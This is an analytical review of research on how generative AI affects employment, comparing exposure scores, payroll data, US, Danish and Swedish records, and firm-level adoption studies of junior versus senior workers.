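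*Mapping AI into Production* comes closer to testing how AI affects demand for labour. The experiment gave 515 high-growth startups AI access, credits and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A random group also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, but their demand for labour didn't change. Higher productivity had let them grow without hiring more people. However, the finding is for labour as a whole, so it wouldn't show a shift in demand from juniors to seniors. Fast-growing startups may also respond differently from an established accounting office with a settled list of clients.

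Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 100,000 engineers at 500 firms that bought licences for AI coding tools at different times. According to Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, engineers finished tasks 8.7% faster after the purchase, and the gains were slightly larger for senior engineers, though that difference could be due to chance. Chen and Stratton found no overall effect on employment and no change in the mix of tasks. Because firms chose when to buy rather than being randomly assigned, early buyers may also have had different hiring plans.

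One reason for the small effect may be that faster coding doesn't speed up the delivery of finished software as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that successive generations of coding tools, up to autonomous agents, raised coding activity by a cumulative 180%. Quartz (2026) reports from the same study that software releases rose by only 20%, because people still had to review and approve the code. Demand for the product also matters. In Chen and Stratton's data, firms that sell software produced more of it after buying the tools, and there were signs that they employed more people. Firms that use software only internally, such as a retailer maintaining its website, increased neither software output nor employment.

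## Whose work is more exposed, juniors' or seniors'

Each of these experiments covers a few tasks in a few occupations. To compare whole jobs across the economy, researchers estimate exposure, and two of the main studies seem to contradict each other about the job ladder. In one, based on US job advertisements, senior posts are more exposed than junior ones, while in the other, based on US résumés, juniors are nearly twice as likely as seniors to work in a highly exposed occupation. The results differ mostly because the studies score different things and define "senior" differently.

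### One score for each occupation

The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations, and gave each task one of three labels:

- **E0, no exposure:** AI would not halve the time the task takes, or would lower the quality of the result.
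- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot such as ChatGPT could at least halve the time at equal quality.
- **E2, exposure through added software:** a chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

Their main index for an occupation is the share of its tasks in E1 plus half the share in E2. Tasks in E2 get half weight because the added software they need takes extra investment.

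The invented accounting office shows how much the weight on E2 tasks matters. Suppose two of the junior accountant's five tasks, drafting tax returns and writing to clients for missing papers, are E1. Two more, entering invoices and reconciling bank statements, are E2 because the AI would need a link to the office's records. The fifth, sitting in on client meetings, is E0. With E2 tasks counted at half, the junior's index is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. It would be 0.4 if E2 tasks counted for nothing and 0.8 if they counted in full.

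Across the economy, exposure generally rises with the preparation an occupation requires. Based on the human raters' labels, the average exposure index is 0.06 for occupations that need almost no preparation, such as dishwashing, and 0.47 for those that usually need a bachelor's degree. It is slightly lower, at 0.43, for those that need a master's degree or more. Preparation is different from seniority, since a newly qualified lawyer and a senior partner belong to the same occupation.

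Junior and senior workers in the same occupation get the same exposure score. GPT-4, which Eloundou and colleagues used as a second rater, labelled every task of accountants and auditors either E1 or E2, and that result applies to both a trainee and the head of the firm. So if junior and senior employment diverge within an occupation, a researcher using these scores can't attribute the divergence to a difference in exposure.

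### Scoring each advertisement

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring individual job advertisements. Lightcast collected more than 188 million US postings between January 2021 and June 2025. Wang and colleagues drew 5% of them at random within each combination of occupation, industry and seniority in each half-year, which gave them 9.37 million. They then scored each posting in four steps:

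1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracts between three and ten tasks from the text. Its instructions are to list only work that this posting describes, and to add nothing from general knowledge of the occupation.
2. The same model matches each task to a group of the skills that Lightcast has listed for the posting. Some groups contain specialised skills, such as a programming language, and others contain common ones, such as communication.
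3. A second model, GPT-5 nano, labels each task E0, E1 or E2.
4. The researchers add up the labels, giving double weight to tasks matched with specialised skills, and compute the index as E1 plus half of E2.

One example is a February 2025 posting for a senior technical consultant. It lists eight tasks, seven specialised (weight 2) and one common (weight 1), for a total weight of 15. Building AI agents that search company documents and helping to improve the development process are specialised tasks rated E2. The other six tasks, which include writing web applications and keeping up with software trends, are rated E1. The index is therefore 11/15 + 0.5 × 4/15 = 0.87.

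The index for their other example, a posting for a retail sales associate, doesn't follow from the stated weights. Only one of the posting's seven tasks, monitoring stock, is E2, and the others are E0. With double weight for specialised skills, that task should count for 2/11 of the total and the index should be 0.09. The paper prints 0.07, which is the result if all seven tasks count equally. The difference is small, but it raises some doubt about whether Wang and colleagues applied the weights consistently.

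Their averages by level are as follows.

| | Junior | Intermediate | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postings | 655,229 | 8,135,089 | 582,774 |
| No exposure (E0) | 45.3% | 51.1% | 21.8% |
| Direct exposure (E1) | 30.6% | 27.3% | 38.3% |
| Exposure through added software (E2) | 24.1% | 21.6% | 39.9% |
| Index (E1 + 0.5 × E2) | 0.426 | 0.381 | 0.582 |

Senior postings are more exposed than junior ones whatever weight E2 tasks get, but the gap grows with that weight. It is 0.08 when only E1 tasks count, 0.16 when E2 tasks count half, and 0.24 when they count in full.

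Wang and colleagues found that senior postings tended to score higher on exposure than junior postings within the same occupation, so the gap isn't only due to which occupations advertise for seniors. Occupation-level scores can't show this difference because they give every job in an occupation the same score.

Exposure also varies a lot among junior postings. Before ChatGPT, internships had an average index of 0.581, close to the 0.595 for senior postings, while other junior postings averaged 0.419. Interns probably do mostly office work, whereas the junior category also includes jobs such as retail sales associate. Graduates starting office careers, the juniors people usually have in mind in this debate, may therefore be about as exposed as seniors.

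### Why résumés point the other way

Hosseini and Lichtinger use the exposure scores that GPT-4 gave occupations for Eloundou and colleagues, and call an occupation highly exposed if its score is in the top quarter. At the average firm in their data, 23% of juniors work in such occupations, compared with 13% of seniors. Because everyone in an occupation has the same score, this gap can only come from juniors and seniors working in different occupations.

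"Senior" also means different things in the two studies. Hosseini and Lichtinger's senior group starts at the third of Revelio Labs' seven seniority levels and includes 45% of the average firm's employees. In Wang and colleagues' data, only 6% of postings are senior, and 87% carry Lightcast's catch-all label "Intermediate".

Regrouping Wang and colleagues' averages shows that the ranking of juniors and seniors depends on where the intermediate postings go. If they are combined with the senior postings, the group averages 0.39, below the junior figure of 0.43. If they are combined with the junior postings, the group averages 0.38, far below the senior figure of 0.58. The first grouping reverses the ranking without changing any labels, and it is closer to Hosseini and Lichtinger's grouping, though neither matches theirs exactly.

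Whether juniors appear more exposed than seniors also depends on the statistic used. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's résumé data, juniors are also more likely than seniors to work in the least exposed quarter of occupations (26% compared with 13%), while seniors are concentrated in the middle. If the low, middle and high bands had average exposure scores of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.65, juniors would average 0.35 and seniors 0.36, even though a far larger share of juniors is in the top band. The data show that juniors are more often highly exposed, but the two groups could still be equally exposed on average.

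Finally, jobs with high turnover make up a larger share of job advertisements than of résumés. A shop that replaces its sales assistants every year advertises far more often than an accounting office whose staff stay for a decade.

The advertisement scores suggest that a senior's tasks are more exposed than a junior's in the same line of work. The résumé figures cannot be used to make that comparison, but they better show where juniors are employed, so they are more useful to a policymaker who wants to know how many juniors work in heavily affected occupations.

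### How far to trust the labels

All of these results depend on labels that language models produced, and the models are not very reliable on single tasks. In Eloundou and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed. But each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time if they had assigned it at random at those rates. The correlation between their labels was just 0.22 for direct exposure and 0.59 for the full index. The two sets of scores were closer still for whole occupations, where mistakes on individual tasks partly cancel out.

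The human ratings aren't a firm standard either. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and often didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. The raters and GPT-4 both had trouble rating two kinds of activity that are common in senior jobs: meetings and negotiations, where using AI would require several people to change their habits, and decisions that by law or custom need human judgement.

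One wrong label can noticeably change the score of a single advertisement. If one of the consultant's specialised E1 tasks were really E0, the index would drop from 0.87 to 0.73. Random errors cancel out in an average over 600,000 postings, but a consistent bias does not. Senior advertisements may contain more abstract duties, like the consultant's contribution to improving the development process, and it is hard to say what halving the time for such a duty would mean. If GPT-5 nano tends to overrate these duties, part of seniors' higher exposure is an error. Wang and colleagues found that their scores, averaged by occupation, correlate highly with the older ones from Eloundou and colleagues. This supports the comparison between occupations, but it can't confirm the difference between juniors and seniors because the older scores don't vary by level.

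The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), seven openly available models rated nearly 19,000 O\*NET tasks twice, using the same label definitions. In one round, the models also received news and research passages about AI, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to break each task into parts and judge it by its most time-consuming part. The average score was 0.47 without this material and 0.31 with it. The number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69 million to 39 million.

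The half weight for E2 has a similar effect. Using the original 2023 scores, Mouchel and colleagues find 5.5 million workers above 0.5 if only direct exposure counts, 36 million if E2 gets half weight and 74 million if it gets full weight. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the choice is about how much credit to give software that doesn't exist yet.

Such software has been arriving since 2023, so a fixed set of labels goes out of date, yet economists were still using the 2023 scores in 2026. Mouchel and colleagues' newer definitions assume an AI agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs through the employee's own account. In the version of their index fitted to recorded use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21. Better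 AI can't explain a fall like the court reporters', so some of these revisions clearly come from changes of model and method. The seven models were also fairly small, so they may have underestimated what larger ones can do.

Wang and colleagues apply one set of definitions to every posting from 2021 to 2025, so any change in the average score over time must come from the postings. But the scores don't track what AI could do in each year. A posting from early 2021 gets a score based on tools that didn't exist when the employer wrote it.

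The definition of E1 excludes tasks that need a company's internal data or systems, which AI agents can increasingly access. As these tasks move from E2 to E1, average exposure will rise faster for seniors than for juniors, because E2 holds 40% of senior task content and 24% of junior task content. If all E2 content moved to E1, the averages would be 0.78 for seniors and 0.55 for juniors.

### How people use AI for junior and senior work

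An exposure score doesn't distinguish between uses of AI that automate work and uses that complement it. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for a difference between junior and senior work in the Anthropic Economic Index, a public dataset that matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. Their data cover one week in November 2025.

The dataset sorts conversations by how the user works with Claude. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a conversation as automating if the user gives an instruction and takes the result, or if it is a "feedback loop" that mixes instruction with some back-and-forth. They count it as complementing if the user learns about something, refines a piece of work with Claude, or asks Claude to check work. They then divide occupations into three groups by the average seniority of the people who held them in January 2023.

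People used AI to automate tasks in 52% of the classified conversations in the most junior group of occupations, 42% in the middle group and 40% in the most senior group. Within broad families of occupations, such as legal or office work, the automating share is also 3.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in seniority. Hosseini and Lichtinger take this as support for their model's assumption that AI mostly automates juniors' tasks.

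The support is weaker than the headline figures suggest, because the dataset leaves about 46% of conversations in the junior group and 29% in the senior group unclassified. As a share of all conversations, automating use is almost the same in both groups, at 28% and 29%. They differ mainly in complementing use. Refining work with the AI accounts for 13% of conversations in the junior group and 23% in the senior group, and checking work for 1% and 4%. If most of the unclassified conversations in the junior group were complementing, the gap in the headline figures would disappear. However, within broad families of occupations, the automating share of all conversations falls somewhat with seniority, by 1.9 points per standard deviation, so the missing labels don't fully explain the pattern.

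Hosseini and Lichtinger also compare occupations rather than individual workers, and they can't identify the users. A finance director who asks Claude to reconcile an account would count towards bookkeeping, and a trainee who asks for help with a strategy paper would count towards management. The data therefore suggest that people delegate the typical tasks of junior occupations to AI somewhat more readily than those of senior occupations, but don't show that junior workers use AI differently from senior ones.

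### Whether more exposed means more harmed

Hosseini and Lichtinger find that at firms that adopted generative AI, junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell after 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, while senior employment kept gaining. Both groups had the same occupation scores, so the scores can't explain the difference. If harm followed exposure, Wang and colleagues' averages would imply the opposite pattern, with seniors most at risk.

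One reason is that Eloundou and colleagues designed their index to score a task no higher if AI takes it over completely than if AI only halves the time it takes. In the accounting office, AI might help a senior write letters of advice in half the time, which makes the letters E1. It might also reconcile bank statements without human help once someone has connected it to the records, which makes reconciliation E2. The letters would count twice as much as the reconciliations in the index, even though the office would no longer need a person to do the reconciliations.

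The 50% threshold also means the labels describe larger savings than experiments usually find. In Noy and Zhang's trial, professionals with ChatGPT spent 40% less time on writing tasks, which would not meet the threshold. Eloundou and colleagues expected real savings to be smaller than their labels implied and set the threshold high partly for that reason.

Exposure is a better guide to where people use AI. Mouchel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 across occupations between the 2023 exposure scores and recorded use of Claude. Part of that correlation is built in, because Anthropic's measure of use leaves out any task that the 2023 scores rated as unexposed. Among the tasks rated as exposed, the scores were hardly better than guessing at predicting which ones people used Claude for.

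Researchers can use exposure scores to choose which occupations to compare, but not to rank juniors and seniors by risk, because risk also depends on how firms use AI and whether their customers buy more. To find out which level has lost jobs, researchers need to count the people employed at each.

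## Payroll and register data on employment by age

Payroll and tax records give the most reliable counts of who has a job, because firms use them to pay wages and taxes, and they cover far more people than most surveys. They usually record a worker's age but not their seniority, so researchers have to use age as a proxy for seniority.

### The gap among young Americans

ADP runs the payroll for US firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed.

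The data show no widespread loss of jobs. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations rose by about 4%. The 19% shortfall applies only to 22- to 25-year-olds, who made up about 7% of the workforce. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

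The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks quickly with age. Growth in the most exposed fifth was 18 percentage points lower than in the least exposed fifth for workers aged 22 to 25, 5 points lower for those aged 26 to 30 and 1 point lower for those aged 31 to 34. Only the gap at ages 22 to 25 is statistically significant. In a sample that also includes firms with a shorter history at ADP, the gap at ages 26 to 30 is 7 points and is also significant.

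Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%. In November 2022, 57% of these workers were in the two most exposed groups, so the 11% fall in those groups took about 6 points off the total, and the 10% growth in the other three groups added back about 4. Employment grew in every older age group over the same period, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40.

The shortfall has also widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which uses a similar sample of ADP firms, finds that young workers' employment has fallen by an average of 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release and risen by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The lab updates these figures monthly on a public dashboard, and in the July 2026 update it described the declines in exposed occupations as still deepening, with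 muted signs of a similar pattern up to age 34.

ADP removes firms' identities from the data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which firms use AI. They instead compared states by their use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, relative to the size of each state's workforce. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and least in the states with the lightest. The states with the heaviest use may simply have many technology companies. But leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the national figures, so a slump in that industry can't be the whole explanation.

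### Hiring, departures and pay

To find out whether the gap came from hiring or departures, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when someone joined a firm's payroll from one month to the next, and a departure when someone left it. Hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so the gap comes from hiring rather than dismissals.

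A general slowdown in hiring could produce some of this pattern without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to start them at 22 or later, whereas many people in less exposed jobs start at 18 and are already on the payroll by 22. If every occupation cut its hiring by the same proportion, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds would therefore fall more in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this but find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where starting ages differ less. The sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small and its numbers fluctuate.

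Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims, by Hyman and co-authors, that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

Base pay has changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed at the same firm, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure. Autor and Thompson argue that losing simple tasks and losing expert tasks have opposite effects on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these effects may be cancelling out, or that employers are slow to change pay. Their records also leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are largest in the most exposed, high-paying occupations.

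### The kinds of work that have lost young people

If AI caused the gap, employment of young workers should have fallen most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index, the same record of Claude conversations that Hosseini and Lichtinger used. They scored each occupation on automating use, complementing use and overall use, then estimated how each score was related to employment growth, holding the other two constant.

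The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with a score one standard deviation higher. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Age | Automating use (March 2025 data) | Complementing use (March 2025 data) | Automating use (later data) | Complementing use (later data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −8.4* | −1.0 |
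| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | −4.1* | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −1.8* | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +1.4* |

Automating use of AI has a strong link to employment, which is strongest for the youngest workers and weakens steadily with age in both datasets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting employment, since neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce it. Complementing use has a much weaker link. It is associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40, but the estimates for young workers are too close to zero to show a benefit or a harm.

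The scores come from only one company's users, and many of the conversations are not labeled as either kind of use. The earliest usage data also date from more than two years after the gap began to open. By then, offices that had stopped replacing juniors might have been delegating more work to AI because they were short of staff, which would produce the same correlation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest why AI might replace juniors in particular. Generative AI learns from text, so it should be better at codified knowledge, which people write down and teach in courses, than at tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from mentors. A new accountant knows the tax rules from a textbook, while a partner has learned over the years which clients tend to forget to mention a second income.

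To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate the descriptions of 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and for tacit knowledge. They told the model to count programming, accounting and law as codified, and negotiation, coaching and mechanical skill as tacit. They then averaged each rating by occupation and split the occupations at the mean. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

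This fits the theory, but the result for juniors is fragile. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the link between codified knowledge and slower growth is no longer statistically significant, while the link between tacit knowledge and growth for experienced workers remains. Colleges largely teach codified knowledge, so it is hard to tell whether the problem is with codified work or graduate work. Averaging by occupation also gives trainee and senior accountants the same score, although the theory is about the difference between them. The paper describes the index as based on education and training requirements in the main text, but on the language model's ratings in the appendix that charts the results.

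### How the headline figure changed

Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13%, using data to July 2025, and then 16%, using data to September 2025. These figures can't be compared directly with the current 19%, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues have changed what they measure.

The earlier figures came from a regression that compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm in the same month. If a firm halved its hiring in every occupation because it had lost a large client, the regression would not count the drop. The 19% figure compares totals across all firms, so it would include the drop if such firms mostly employed young people in exposed jobs. By the same measure, the shortfall in July 2025 was 15%.

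The earlier percentages also look slightly too high. In their November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave the 16% estimate as a decline of 15 log points, the logarithmic units of the regression, which is a fall of about 14%. The 16% figure measures the less exposed group's gain relative to the exposed group, and is larger because it is calculated from a smaller base. The original 13% likewise corresponds to a fall of about 11%.

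For the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores. Where possible, they also used workers' job histories to fill in missing occupations, which affect about 30% of the sample. The simple comparison changed little, but the within-firm estimates weakened. The table gives them as percentage falls for workers aged 22 to 25. The strict version includes only firms that hire young people regularly and employ enough of them in each exposure group.

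| Data | Firms included | Most exposed fifth | Next most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release | Strict | −11% | −10% |
| June 2026, revised data | Strict | −5% (not significant) | −12% |
| June 2026, revised data | Nearly all | −7% | −11% |

The estimate for the most exposed fifth, where an AI effect should be largest, has halved and is no longer distinguishable from zero under the original rules. The estimate for the next fifth is steady at 10% to 12%. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, which summarizes the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI has caused. The gap also shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence between occupations predates ChatGPT.

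The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in a February 2026 update that, with the fullest set of controls, the declines in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. The lab thinks that factors other than AI probably caused the earlier declines. A fall that began in 2024 would be easier to attribute to AI than one that began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but the 19% figure, which is measured from November 2022, would then include a period when AI was probably not responsible.

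### Checks against national data

ADP's clients are larger than the average American employer and concentrated in manufacturing and the Northeast, according to ADP Research, so they are not a representative sample. The study also leaves out firms that opened, closed or changed payroll provider during the period, so it misses any juniors who found work at new businesses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points at ADP's clients, but by only 2 points in the survey. The survey estimate's margin of error runs from a 5.5-point shortfall for the most exposed group to a slight advantage.

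The difference comes mostly from a few industries. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23 points among ADP's clients and 21 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, the gap is 7 points among ADP's clients, while in the survey the exposed occupations did 25 points better than the least exposed. ADP's sample also has too many young workers in the first set of industries (34%, compared with 22% nationally) and too few in the second (16%, compared with 24%). Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the disagreement. With unweighted counts, the survey's overall gap rises from 2 points to about 5.

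The decline therefore seems to be real in the industries that employ most consultants, programmers and bankers, but 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole. Some young people who would once have joined an ADP client may be doing similar work at a hospital or a public agency. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise such moves to employers outside their sample as a particular concern.

Official US records cover almost all employers but don't list workers' occupations. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, therefore measures exposure to AI by industry and state, so an accountant and a receptionist at the same Ohio accounting firm get the same score. In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state groups, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12%, adjusted for other factors, in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Employment in less exposed industries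 was stable. The fall appeared in most sectors and, as in the ADP data, came mostly from reduced hiring.

Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment, the number hires are divided by, had fallen. For example, an industry that hired 300 people a year when it had 1,000 young workers had a hiring rate of 30%. If it now has 880 young workers and hires 264 a year, its rate is again 30%, even though it hires 36 fewer people a year.

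This is the best evidence that the ADP pattern isn't limited to ADP's clients. But the fall in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have reorganised their work around it. Firms might have hired less in anticipation, as they do in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model with dismissal costs. Something else could also have been reducing hiring, and Tucker finds some earlier shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic.

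Official data that combine workers of all ages show little or no harm to employment from AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites work by the Budget Lab at Yale that found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment, and a study by Johnston and Makridis that found employment growing in more exposed sectors. Employment could still have fallen among young workers, who are too small a group to change the totals much.

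The main US household survey, the Current Population Survey, records age and occupation but covers too few people to measure employment changes among young workers reliably. It includes between 44,000 and 51,000 employed people a month across all ages and occupations, whereas the ADP sample has at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25 alone. Chandar, one of the three researchers behind the ADP study, used the survey in a 2025 paper and found little difference between employment trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Chandar also warned that the sample was too small for reliable results on young workers.

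Fairlie and Wu used the same survey to test whether unemployment has risen among recent graduates, a question that doesn't require dividing people by occupation. They defined recent graduates as people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who are no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They found no jump, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but this wider measure also showed no significant increase in 2026.

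Both this result and the 19% shortfall could be right. If a graduate can't get a junior analyst's job and becomes a store manager instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses. If AI has closed off some junior office jobs, the main harm so far may be that graduates start in different, perhaps worse, jobs rather than that they can't find work.

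In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues against an AI effect by noting that unemployment has risen over the past three years both for young graduates and for young people without a degree, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This suggests a wider problem in the youth labour market. It doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI, because some exposed jobs, such as customer service, don't need a degree, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a gap in those occupations as well.

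### Denmark and Sweden

Danish researchers can link employment records to data on who uses AI, which the ADP study could not do. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. Their second survey, in late 2024, had responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of everyone's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

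The first comparison was between workers who used chatbots and similar workers who didn't. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT was released. Two years after its release, the difference-in-differences estimates for earnings and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said they saved over an hour a day.

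Everyone in this comparison had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it can't show whether graduates were failing to get into those occupations. To examine that, Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with those that didn't. They found the same decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations as in the US, but it was no larger at the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Those workplaces had no unusual change in hiring, departures or total employment, among young workers or anyone else, even where the employer had also bought its own chatbot and trained staff to use it.

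The strongest evidence in the register data against AI as the main cause is that the losses among juniors were not concentrated in firms that had adopted chatbots. It isn't conclusive, because other firms may have cut junior hiring in anticipation of AI, which Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge would push their estimates towards zero. They think effects on non-adopters are small, partly because the 11 occupations they studied kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. But that share covers all ages, so it could hide a loss among the young. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a much smaller change than redesigning a department around AI, so the finding may not apply to firms that go that far.

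Danish employers had changed workers' tasks but not hiring. At workplaces with active AI initiatives, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the technology, such as checking its output, compared with 8% where the employer had no such initiatives. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation since 2022, particularly into IT support and clerical jobs, which don't require formal credentials. Those who moved tended to enter better-paid occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard can't tell whether AI gave them enough expertise to qualify or whether people who are new to a job have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. The first explanation would be good news for people trying to get onto the job ladder.

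Differences between the Danish and American labour markets don't easily explain the result. Danes use chatbots about as much as Americans do, hiring and dismissal are similarly cheap, and most Danish workers in the 11 occupations negotiate their pay every year. The timing of the data matters more, because the Danish records stop at the end of 2024 and the US gap has grown since then. The records also predate most firms' use of AI agents, which can replace more of a junior worker's tasks than a chatbot can.

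In Sweden, Lodefalk and co-authors compared more and less exposed jobs at the same employer and found a 5.5% fall in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations. This is compatible with the Danish finding, which comes from comparing employers that encourage AI with employers that don't. When Humlum and Vestergaard compare occupations by exposure, they see young workers losing ground in Denmark too. The Swedish and Danish results would conflict only if the losses in Sweden turned out to be larger at firms that use AI.

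The Swedish estimate is a comparison within employers, so its nearest US equivalents are the within-firm estimates of 5% to 12%, not the 19% figure. The difference between the two countries may therefore be smaller than the gap between the headline figures.

Employment law could still make a difference. Swedish employers must generally lay off their most recent recruits first, and dismissing people is harder in Sweden than in Denmark. A Swedish firm that is unsure how many juniors it will need in two years therefore has more reason than a Danish one to delay hiring them. If this is the explanation, young Swedes could be losing jobs because of what employers expect AI to do, before it has replaced anyone's work.

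## What happens inside firms that adopt generative AI

Researchers need to know which firms use AI, and since when, to separate employers' expectations about AI from its use. ADP's payroll records contain neither fact, so Hosseini and Lichtinger looked in job advertisements for firms that had adopted it.

### Finding the adopting firms

Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one job advertisement for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work. To find these advertisements, they searched 198.8 million US postings from September 2021 onwards for keywords such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering". About 603,000 contained one, but many of those mentioned AI only in passing, so they used a language model to pick out the integrator jobs, which left about 132,000 postings.

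By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms (3.7%) had met this test. These adopters account for 16% of the jobs. They employ 546 people on average, compared with 108 at non-adopters. Juniors make up 41% of staff at adopters and 55% at non-adopters. Just over half of the adopters are in information or professional services.

An advertisement for an integrator shows that a firm wanted to use AI, but not that it did. To check for actual use, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched workers' descriptions of their own jobs on LinkedIn. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share mentioning generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms. The two groups therefore do differ, although even in late 2024 only about 6% of the descriptions at adopters mentioned the technology.

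### Junior employment after adoption

Hosseini and Lichtinger first compare firms that adopted generative AI at any time with firms that never did. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel in the two groups. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change.

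The triple difference also compares juniors with seniors at the same firm. Hosseini and Lichtinger let juniors and seniors follow separate paths in each industry, so a slump in junior hiring across the information sector wouldn't count as an effect of adoption. The estimate is again about 9% after six quarters. Something other than AI could explain this only if it hit juniors but not seniors, and hit adopters harder than other firms in their industry.

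Both of these methods treat a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised for an integrator in 2025. The event study instead counts time from the quarter in which each firm first placed such an advertisement. In the eight quarters before that date, junior employment at adopters does not differ significantly from that at other firms. It starts to fall about two quarters afterwards and is 8% lower after eight quarters. Senior employment shows no comparable fall. A single nationwide shock would not easily produce this pattern, because the firms first advertised at different times.

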